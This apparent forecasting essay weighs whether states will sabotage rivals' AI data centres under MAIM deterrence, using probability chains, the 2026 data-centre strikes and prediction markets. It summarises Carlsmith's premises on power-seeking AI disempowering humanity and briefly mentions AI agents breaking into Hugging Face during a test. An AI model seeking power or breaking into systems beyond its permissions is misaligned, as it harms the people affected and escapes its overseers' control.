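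Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, on most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce ASI. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, but it is a fair reply to the claim that vague threats never work.

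A harder problem is how the attacker would get its information. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach that it would need inspectors to detect. He says the state would have to threaten other targets, such as AI projects that aren't dangerous or things unrelated to AI, and he knows of no precedent for that. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, also considers reliable observation harder than MAIM's inventors admit.

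Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defence of their policy, but a forecaster still has to account for poor visibility. A government that can't see what its rival is doing might miss the moment to attack or attack a harmless project by mistake. Poor visibility should therefore lower confidence in any estimate, high or low.

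### Whether sabotage would achieve enough

Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could stop the other's AI programme without nuclear weapons, because it would have to hit hundreds of targets. Abecassis thinks most sabotage would cause delay rather than failure, because developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never halted them, though he admits that this is a small sample.

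Delaying the leading project may be enough to overtake it if its lead is short. An American project that is six months ahead and loses a year will fall behind, while one that is two years ahead will still finish first. But a rival has less to fear from a six-month lead, unless progress has become so fast that six months is decisive. The case for sabotage is therefore strongest when recursive self-improvement has begun but the leader isn't yet far ahead, and that period might not last long.

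Even a credible threat might fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on in case the sabotage fails. Suppose an ASI project would be worth 100 to State B, and State A's sabotage would work nine times out of ten. Stopping gives State B nothing, while carrying on gives it an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10.

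Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a developer that continues would have to pay for protection and spare capacity. If that costs 15, State B loses 5 on average by continuing and should stop. But they also describe the prize as close to world domination. If it is worth 1,000, State B gains 100 − 15 = 85 on average by continuing. The more valuable ASI seems, the more reason a rival has to attack and the less likely its threats are to work, so high stakes make MAIM more convincing as a forecast of sabotage but less convincing as a forecast of successful deterrence.

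Developers could also make their sites harder to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to avoid hardening that a rival might see as a serious escalation, but companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep thieves and hackers out. Frelinger and Mueller, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Better protection would presumably prevent some attacks, but it could also leave a frightened rival with only the most violent options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

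### Whether fear of escalation would prevent it

Even an attack that would work may be too dangerous to order. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would probably be riskier still. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

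Hendrycks and Khoja think this objection confuses MAIM with the dangers of ASI in general. They write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate, and that MAIM would at least make it more orderly. "Unavoidable" is too strong, because in the bargaining model two rational states that distrust each other stay at peace if war would be destructive enough, even when one expects to grow much weaker.

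Governments might also consider such attacks unthinkable. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI model is normal business today, while firing missiles at a data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their reply is good for a forecast that covers thirty years but weaker for one that covers five. Norms are also less of an obstacle to cyberattacks, which states already carry out against one another.

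People who find MAIM plausible differ in how confident they are. Its inventors "expect" it to become the default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a regime of sabotage threats "may be a default", but would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt the other's projects. Neither phrase comes with a probability.

### Three premises and a number

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) splits the forecast into three premises and gives a numerical estimate for each. Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the co-author of Wildeford's essay. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is the leader and China the saboteur.

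| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. | about 70% |
| If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. | about 60% |
| If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. | about 60% |

The first premise would hold if China expected the Communist Party to lose power or the country to stop being a great power. Delaney thinks that if progress is very fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is very slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead. He expects something in between, lasting months or years. One reason to doubt the premise is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

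On the second premise, he sees a commitment problem because nobody could hold the United States to a promise about how it would use ASI. But China may fear retaliation or believe it can copy American advances quickly enough. He puts the probability at 60 per cent because the strategic logic seems strong to him but the decision would be psychologically and institutionally difficult.

On the third, he expects Americans to care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. If China offered to limit its own AI development, the United States would also find it easier to accept a slowdown. But the Americans might think China was bluffing, or politicians might refuse to look weak.

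Multiplying the three estimates gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or about 25 per cent. Delaney writes "about" before each estimate, so it is worth checking how much small changes matter. If every premise is ten points lower, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 per cent. If every premise is ten points higher, it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 39 per cent. A forecaster could therefore agree with Delaney to within ten points on everything and still reach an answer more than two and a half times as high as somebody else's.

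Those are the extremes of the eight combinations possible when each premise moves ten points up or down. The other six give between 20 and 30 per cent. The extremes would be unlikely if the three errors were independent, but the errors may well go together, since a forecaster who exaggerates how seriously governments take ASI will probably do so in all three premises.

### Why the word "if" matters

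Delaney describes his premises as "largely independent" before he multiplies them. They don't need to be. The rule for the probability that several things all happen is

P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 if 1) × P(3 if 1 and 2)

and it holds however closely the premises are connected, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. Delaney worded his second and third premises in this way, so the multiplication is correct if he also thought about them in this way when he chose the numbers.

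It is a mistake to estimate each premise on its own and then multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that China would carry out effective attacks with probability 60 per cent if it expected to lose nearly all its power, and 10 per cent otherwise. Given a 70 per cent chance that it expects such a loss, the overall probability of attacks is (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 45 per cent. A forecaster who put 45 per cent in the chain instead of 60 would get 0.7 × 0.45 × 0.6, or about 19 per cent instead of 25. That is too low because the 0.7 and the 45 per cent both allow for the possibility that China doesn't expect such a loss.

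A later premise can also affect an earlier one. Delaney notes that China will be less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response, so attacks will tend to happen when China has reason to think the United States will back down. Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious or determined. A cautious government would back down 90 per cent of the time and a determined one 20 per cent, which averages 55 per cent. But suppose China can partly tell which kind it faces, and attacks 80 per cent of the time if the government is cautious and 40 per cent if it is determined. China would then attack 60 per cent of the time overall, two-thirds of those attacks would be against cautious governments, and the Americans would back down after about 67 per cent of attacks. With 70 per cent for the first premise, the whole chain gives 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent using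 the simple average of 55.

A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by imagining that the earlier premises have already come true. To estimate the third, the forecaster should picture a China frightened enough to attack and skilled enough to delay the Americans by six months, and then ask what Washington would do.

### Too many stages

Joseph Carlsmith used the same method earlier in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on whether AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true.

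| Carlsmith's premise, simplified | Estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals. | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power over people in very harmful ways. | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power. | 40% |
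| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Carlsmith's estimates multiply to about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest changes to every premise are enough to produce a difference of that size. If each estimate is ten points higher, with the last one capped at 100 per cent, the product is nearly 13 per cent. If each is ten points lower, it is under 2 per cent. The higher result is almost eight times the lower one, compared with less than three times for Delaney's three premises.

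Long chains also tend to give answers that are too low. Almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough steps, because people are reluctant to call a step 97 per cent likely and may write 80 or 90 instead. Somebody could divide Delaney's second premise, which is given 60 per cent, into four steps: China notices the danger, its leaders agree to act, the operation succeeds and the delay lasts six months. If each step gets a cautious-sounding 80 per cent, the product is 41 per cent, even though nothing about China has changed. The steps would have to average about 88 per cent to get back to 60.

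Forecasters also forget that the earlier steps change the probability of the later ones. A government that has noticed the danger, agreed to act and prepared an operation is much more determined than most, so the chance that it will follow through should be higher than it would have seemed at the start. Forecasters can check for this mistake by estimating the probability of the final outcome directly before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the direct estimate is 30 per cent and the product is 5 per cent, at least one of them is wrong, and it may be the product.

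However, an argument with few premises can leave assumptions unstated. China could believe that an American ASI would ruin it and still have no reason to attack if the United States never came close to building one. Delaney's list has no separate premise for that possibility, so his 60 per cent for the second premise has to allow for it. Readers can't tell how much of the remaining 40 per cent is the chance that China chooses not to attack and how much is the chance that the United States never comes close to building ASI.

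### Other routes to the same outcome

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises gives the chance of one route to an outcome. Delaney presents his 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months, but on his own definitions that chance should be higher. His second premise already requires the attacks to have caused a six-month delay, whatever the United States does next, so the first two premises alone give 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down.

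The United States might also slow down because it expects China to attack, in which case China wouldn't need to. Delaney mentions this possibility, and MAIM's inventors hope for it, but the product of the premises' probabilities doesn't include it because the second premise requires attacks to happen.

Other countries could be involved. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI, and the United States might attack China if China took the lead. If a forecaster gives the main route a 25 per cent chance and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of the same outcome by some other route when the main one fails, the total is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.10) = 32.5 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities in a single chain therefore gives a minimum for the total, provided that the chain's premises are right.

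### From Delaney's question to the sabotage question

Delaney's 25 per cent looks like an answer to the sabotage question, but almost every term is different.

| Term | Delaney's estimate | The sabotage question |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | China | any state |
| Target | American AI development, including researchers and the power grid | an AI data centre in another state |
| Effect | at least six months' delay | a physical attack, even a failed one, or a cyberattack that stops most of the site for a week |
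| What happens next | the United States backs down | irrelevant |
| Motive | to avoid losing power | to slow AI development, with documents to show it in the stricter wording |
| Deadline | none | the end of 2031 |

The assassination of several leading researchers could count for Delaney but not for the sabotage question, while a missile that missed Northfield could do the reverse. The requirement for a documented motive is a particular problem because Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. If they are right, their forecast could come true several times and a question with that requirement could still resolve as "no".

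A rough conversion has to start from 42 per cent, because the answer to the sabotage question doesn't depend on whether the United States backs down. Suppose, for illustration, that half of that probability falls before the end of 2031, that three-quarters of those cases include a qualifying attack on a data centre, and that documents establish the motive in time in one in five of the cases with an attack.

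0.42 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 ≈ 3 per cent

A forecaster would then raise the estimate to account for other attackers and for attacks that cause less than six months' delay. This calculation is also a chain, with three extra stages and invented numbers, so it has all the weaknesses of the longer chains.

The missing deadline matters a lot. Someone who expects ASI in the 2040s might put only a tenth of the probability before the end of 2031, which would cut the result fivefold, from about 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Raising or lowering Delaney's estimates for his first two premises by ten points each moves the 42 per cent only to 56 or 30. Two people could therefore accept all his estimates and still give very different answers to the sabotage question because they disagree about when ASI will come.

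## What attacks and disputes so far show

When Delaney made his estimates in 2025, no state had used drones or missiles against a public cloud data centre. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes Iran's strikes of March 2026 as the first such attacks. By early December 2026, Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine had all attacked data centres of some kind. All these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons, and none of the attackers is on record as saying it wanted to slow a rival's AI.

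### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS site damaged it. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran aimed at the Emirati sites, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target.

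Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified the attacks by saying the sites supported hostile military and intelligence work, according to thepublic.info's *When drones strike data centres*. They also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they considered targets, including facilities of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. 聯合新聞網's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*, a Taiwanese summary of CNN's reporting, adds that Iran later attacked Amazon in Bahrain a second time, with missiles, and that Iran and the United States had by then hit at least five data centres between them. One was in Iran, and David Goldman, in an article carried by Egypt Independent, presents the American attack on it as a response to Iran's attacks.

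Half a year later, AWS was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites, according to a September notice quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies. The notice describes damage to the buildings and the power supply, as well as damage from the water used to put out the fires. The number of AI chips in the buildings is not publicly known, so a forecaster can count these as attacks on compute but not as confirmed attacks on AI hardware.

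### Russia and Ukraine

Ukraine struck a data centre before Iran did, when its drones hit one in February 2026 in Prymorsk, a Ukrainian town under Russian occupation. Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* quotes the unit responsible as saying that such strikes disrupt Russian command and logistics. The unit attacked an electrical substation and an airbase in the same operation. Russia had hit Ukrainian data centres too, including one in July, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

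In September, Russia began a campaign of such attacks. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists the targets and the Russian defence ministry's reason for each. The ministry said the De Novo data centre in Kyiv processed military intelligence, New-Telco exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry, and United DC handled international communications for the security services. It gave similar reasons for attacks on sites belonging to Vodafone, Omega Telecom and a bank. On 2 December, Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro that, the ministry said, helped the Ukrainian army process intelligence and satellite images. The ministry objected to the intelligence work itself, though AI software may well do some of the processing.

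Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that the campaign damaged the data centres of at least eight companies, and that the ministry also called it "a forced digital detox". The joke suggests that disrupting ordinary life was part of the purpose, or at least a welcome result.

Attacks on data centres have sometimes caused little disruption. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* describes the destruction on 23 September of a Kyiv data centre used by the hosting company MiroHost. Only about one in 20 of MiroHost's customers suffered disruption, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia in case of an attack.

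Ukraine replied between 8 and 11 October with drone strikes on three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. On 14 October its drones hit a site at Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte was also hit. Payments, navigation and cloud services failed across the country.

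After the first strike, President Zelensky told journalists "We hit back" and said he couldn't give all the details. An official familiar with the operation said Ukraine wanted to show Russia that it could respond in kind, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026). UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, which summarises a Politico report, says the strikes were also meant to disrupt military planning and communications.

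### Whether the October strikes hit AI hardware

The Yandex strikes are the best-supported case of damage to a country's AI programme. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Yandex's three supercomputers are in the data centres that Ukraine struck, and they run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* reports an investigation by the Russian-language outlet T-invariant, which found that all three machines had shut down indefinitely. According to this report, cleaning the servers could take up to six months, and replacing ruined chips could take years.

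Those estimates may be too high. A supercomputer stops when its building loses power, even if no chip is damaged. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026) reports that a week after the first strike, neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether supercomputers were damaged. The researcher Oleg Shakirov told Politico that the scale of the damage was unknown, but that two sites still being offline suggested it was significant.

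Balakovo is a different case because the supercomputer planned for it, which would be Russia's biggest, isn't due to start until 2027. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) shows damage to a building still under construction. Sberbank said all its services were running normally, as one would expect if the building wasn't yet in use. Such an attack could delay future AI work without interrupting current services.

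The Yandex case bears on the earlier dispute over whether sabotage can delay a rival long enough to matter. If T-invariant is right, strikes on three sites left a leading developer without its main training machines for at least several months. But Yandex had concentrated its machines in very few places, and sanctions stop it from simply ordering new ones. An American developer could rent capacity from another cloud company or buy replacement chips. MiroHost and Amazon's customers recovered because data can be copied to another country beforehand. A developer can protect a trained model the same way, but not its chips.

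### Why the counts differ

A base rate for attacks on data centres depends on which source is used, because sources give different totals for the same month. Euronews counted five Russian sites on 23 October. Three weeks later, LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026) reported that Ukraine had hit six of the 12 large data centres run by Yandex, VK and Sberbank. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* counts regions, not data centres, and its list of owners includes the Federal Tax Service, which LB.ua's total of 12 leaves out. The LB.ua and TechRadar figures therefore probably don't describe the same set of buildings.

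On the Ukrainian side, Meduza counts companies. That total can be higher or lower than a count of sites, because one company can lose several sites and several companies can lose equipment in one building. A count of attacks would also differ, since an army can hit one site twice. Sources disagree about which target was the largest. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* is about the 63-megawatt Yandex site at Kaluga, while Cyprus Mail calls Balakovo the largest.

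A forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by treating a campaign as one event. For example, six years of attacks involving Iraq were closer to one series than to six separate cases.

| Date in 2026 | Attacker and target | Motive given | AI hardware hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ukraine: Prymorsk, under Russian occupation | to disrupt command and logistics | unknown |
| March and later | Iran: Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain | the sites' support for enemy forces | unconfirmed |
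| After Iran's first strikes | United States: a data centre in Iran | response to Iran's attacks, in press accounts | unknown |
| July; September to December | Russia: many sites in Ukraine | military communications and intelligence, for the strikes from September | unconfirmed |
| 8–11 October | Ukraine: three Yandex sites | retaliation; military disruption, in press accounts | very probably, extent disputed |
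| 14 October | Ukraine: Sberbank's site at Balakovo | retaliation | supercomputer not yet running |
| October | Ukraine: VKontakte and tax-service sites | retaliation | unknown |

### Attacks on compute and attacks over AI

All the cases in the table are attacks on compute, meaning attacks that damage chips, a data centre or its power supply, whatever the reason. On the public record up to 2 December 2026, none of them is an attack over AI, meaning one that a state makes mainly to slow a rival's AI development.

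A strike can derail AI research without having been ordered for that purpose, and this difference between effect and purpose is easy to miss in news coverage. The title of Mehr News' *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* means "War over processing power", but the Iranian agency argues that Iran was entitled to hit data centres that supported American military operations. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) and ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) both connect the October strikes with Russian AI, CNA in describing the attack and ABC News in describing its results.

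Balakovo comes closest to being an exception. If the building wasn't in use, Ukraine can't have hit it to interrupt payments or military communications. It may have wanted to prevent the supercomputer from opening, but it may also have wanted to inflict a large financial loss on Sberbank, or to show that its drones could reach Russia's most prestigious data centre. The rest of the campaign looks more like retaliation than an attempt to slow Russian AI. To slow Russian AI, Ukraine needed to hit only the sites with supercomputers, but it also hit a social network and the tax service. Yandex's sites support taxis, shops and payments as well as AI, so they would have been obvious targets even for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt daily life.

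Ukraine also had little reason to fear that Russia would win an AI race. Cyprus Mail puts Russia's leading models up to nine months behind those of the United States and China, while the Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate of three to five years for the country as a whole. Even the shorter lag is not alarming, because Russia has so little hardware. The Council expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race. The strikes neither confirm nor refute MAIM, because nobody thought Russia was close to superintelligence.

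Some attacks fall between the two groups. Mehr News points out that the American armed forces use Palantir's Maven system to help identify targets. A state that bombed a data centre to disable Maven would be attacking AI, but its aim would be to stop the use of an existing system in the current war, and the owner's next model might still arrive on schedule. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that analysts saw the March strikes as a sign of a new kind of war in which AI has an increasingly strategic role. That is a reasonable prediction about military targets, but it doesn't answer the sabotage question, which is about AI development.

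### Why the stated motives may mislead

Governments have a legal reason to describe every data centre they attack as a military target. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the laws of war, told Politico that a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Storing military intelligence could be enough, but running propaganda accounts wouldn't be. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks the Ukrainian strikes probably broke the law.

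A government would have trouble meeting either condition if it bombed a civilian AI laboratory out of fear of next year's model. It would have a stronger case if it said the laboratory was helping the enemy's army, which would often be partly true. All the motives in the table were stated by parties with an interest in sounding lawful or justified, so they are weak evidence against a hidden second motive. But they are good evidence on the documented-motive version of the sabotage question, which depends on what governments say and release.

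The table also omits covert sabotage. A fire or a long cyberattack at a data centre might be the work of a foreign state that never admits it, and a list of drone strikes wouldn't include such cases. The second group may therefore not be empty. The July break-in at Hugging Face doesn't belong in it, because AI agents carried out the break-in during a test and no state had ordered it.

Some of the 2026 attacks also fit the any-attack wording awkwardly. Prymorsk is in Ukraine, so Ukraine was not attacking another state's territory when it hit the data centre there. The March damage in Bahrain came from a strike nearby, and a judge would have to decide whether Iran had attacked the data centre or something close to it. The Kaluga attack was one of the most damaging of the year, but it clearly wouldn't count, because the site's 63 megawatts is below the suggested minimum of 100. A minimum of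 50 megawatts would include it, but the forecaster has to choose the minimum before the period starts in January 2027.

### Export controls and smuggling

States have openly used export licensing rather than force to hold back a rival's computing. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China AI chips above certain performance limits or equipment for making advanced chips. The department said one aim was to restrict China's ability to build supercomputers. Nvidia designed slower chips to stay within the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover those too.

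The policy has since become less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had made to comply with the rules, but relented within months. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the sales. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against H200 sales with a case-by-case review.

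The decision to allow sales of better chips to China for a quarter of the proceeds counts against the idea that Washington already sees the race in the way MAIM requires. A government that expected to lose its independence if China pulled ahead would be unlikely to allow those sales. Supporters of the decision reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. If they are right, the United States could still be trying to stay ahead, but in a way that gives it less reason to use force and China less reason to feel cornered.

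Smuggling also reduces the pressure. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or roughly 1 per cent of the 500,000 a year in the Emirates' agreement with the United States. This is a minimum for smuggling as a whole, since it excludes networks that haven't been caught.

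Russia has to buy advanced chips through third countries, which takes longer and costs several times as much, according to LB.ua. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the industry was already struggling to find enough chips and electricity before October. Sanctions and drone strikes reinforce each other, because destroying a chip does more lasting harm when the owner can't replace it. Export controls therefore make a state easier to set back, as well as strengthening its motive to attack.

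### How the strikes moved compute and who controls it

Iran's strikes changed the plans of companies it hadn't named as targets. Pure Data Centre Group, a London company with more than a gigawatt of capacity operating or in development, paused all its investment in the Middle East after a missile or drone damaged one of its sites. *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026) reports that investors are rethinking a trillion-dollar plan to build data centres in the Gulf.

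The largest project in doubt is Stargate UAE, a campus for OpenAI and its partners that was originally planned to cover ten square miles. Iran has threatened it by name, and the Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that it is under review. Insurance against war damage has become more expensive. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

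Reviews and pauses fall far short of cancellations, but they may turn out to have larger effects than the loss of two Amazon sites. They could also slow the growth of AI in the Gulf even if Iran never aimed at that, which is another reason not to infer a motive from a result. A threat against an AI campus also does not count as an attack on one. The security chief was threatening to hit the Gulf states' economies in a war, and he did not mention what anyone might be training there.

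In Russia, the shortage led to a domestic contest over computing capacity. TechRadar reports that nearly 90 per cent of Russian cloud capacity was already in use by November, and that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of spare data-centre capacity, less than the Kaluga site alone was built to use. President Putin then ordered private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for Russian information services. The owners can keep using the reserved capacity until a government commission calls for it, and then must hand it over within 24 hours.

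Putin used a decree to obtain a claim on ten per cent of capacity, roughly all that was spare, without physically seizing any servers. Some companies have begun moving work to Kazakhstan, and others are considering Belarus. People in the industry describe these as backup sites, and the scale of the moves is unclear. If more companies set up such backups, a later attacker will have to hit more sites in more countries to have the same effect.

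### How far the record should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a forecaster should change a belief in response to evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gave a 5 per cent chance to the belief that states now attack data centres to slow a rival's AI. If the belief is true, a year with strikes like these was 90 per cent likely. If it is false, such a year was still fairly likely, say 60 per cent, because Russia and Ukraine were already bombing each other's power supplies, refineries and warehouses.

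New probability = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.05 × 0.9) + (0.95 × 0.6)] = 0.045 ÷ 0.615 ≈ 7 per cent

Confidence in the belief rises by only about two percentage points after a year of data centre fires, because this evidence is only 1.5 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false.

One attack with a documented AI motive could raise the probability that the belief is true from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent. This assumes that such an attack is 20 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. The starting odds of 1 to 19 would then become 20 to 19.

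| Evidence | How many times likelier if the belief is true | 5 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The strikes of 2026 | 1.5 | 7 per cent |
| The same, if they were only 30 per cent likely otherwise | 3 | 14 per cent |
| One attack with a documented AI motive | 20 | 51 per cent |

The second row shows where two careful people could differ. Someone who thinks armies would normally leave commercial data centres alone will find the strikes more surprising and change their forecast more, but will still end up at only 14 per cent.

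Running the calculation once for every strike would overstate the evidence, because the strikes were not independent. Six strikes, each 1.5 times more likely if the belief is true, would multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, and raise the probability from 5 to 37 per cent. But Ukraine attacked Yandex because Russia had attacked Kyiv, so once we know about Russia's campaign, Ukraine's adds much less evidence.

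The lack of an attack over AI is evidence too. The documented attack would be 20 times likelier under the belief if its chance of happening during 2026 was, for example, 30 per cent when the belief is true and 1.5 per cent when it is false. The smaller figure allows for a government that misdescribes its own motive. The chance of seeing no such attack was then 70 per cent if the belief is true and 98.5 per cent if it is false, so its absence multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.985, or about 0.71. Applying this to the 7 per cent, and treating the two pieces of evidence as independent, brings the estimate back down to about 5 per cent. A forecaster who raises the estimate after every strike but never lowers it when no attack over AI occurs will drift upwards whether or not the belief is true.

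The probability for the any-attack wording should move much more, because that wording covers any attack by a state on an AI data centre. AWS began renting out computing power in 2006. One year with an attack on a public cloud site in the 21 years since would give a five-year probability of 22 per cent, by the same method as for nuclear facilities. That is probably too low, because the same wars may still be unsettled when the forecast period begins. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that 2026 would be the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centres became commonplace.

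The size limit and the requirement that the target be an AI data centre, however, lower the probability. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that some state will attack another's data centre between 2027 and the end of 2031 and, if so, a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the targets will be large enough and do enough AI work to count. The probability of a qualifying attack is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 per cent, about twice the 15 per cent used earlier to illustrate this wording. The 2 per cent for the documented-motive wording would hardly change.

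## What forecasting panels, scenarios and war games add

A forecaster who has reached 2 per cent for the documented-motive wording and 32 per cent for the any-attack wording can compare those figures with other people's judgement. Forecasting panels supply probabilities, which can be scored later. Scenarios describe how an attack might come about, and in war games players make the decisions that might lead to one, but neither produces a probability.

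### Questions close to the sabotage question

Some of the closest questions are on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* stood at 89 per cent. The answer would be "yes" even if a few activists broke into a data centre and guards caught them before they damaged anything, so the figure is less alarming than it looks next to 2 per cent. The market had only 21 traders. Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* stood at 7 per cent with three traders, any of whom could have moved the figure with a small bet.

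In Manifold's *Will there be an airstrike*, traders who had already placed their bets argued about the motive behind reported damage to a computing centre at Sharif University in Tehran. One found the case hard to judge, while another said that strikes on data centres in the Russia-Ukraine war hadn't counted.

Larger crowds have estimated the probability of a war over Taiwan. Metaculus combines people's forecasts without betting. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), a question on the site, covers several dates, each with a separate probability. On 18 November 2025, 886 forecasters gave 0.4 per cent for an invasion by 2026 and 10 per cent for one by 2028. "By 2026" means before 1 January 2026, so the first figure covered only the next six weeks.

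The forecast for 2028 had fallen quickly. In July 2025, Metaculus showed 20 per cent for 2028, 30 per cent for 2030 and 41 per cent for 2035. If the risk were the same every month, the shorter time remaining would alone have lowered the 2028 forecast from 20 to about 17.5 per cent by mid-November. The rest of the drop must have come from people changing their minds or from different people taking part. By contrast, Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) stayed at 40 per cent for 2030 and 70 per cent for 2035 that autumn. Only about 90 people had answered it, and few of them may have returned to update their forecasts. All these figures are now a year old, so they can't be treated as current.

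A war over Taiwan would matter mainly under the any-attack wording. Suppose such a war has a 25 per cent chance of starting in time, and half of such wars would include an attack on a large AI data centre. That gives 12.5 per cent, well over a third of the 32 per cent. Neither an invasion by itself nor the destruction of TSMC's chip factories would count, because neither is an attack on a data centre.

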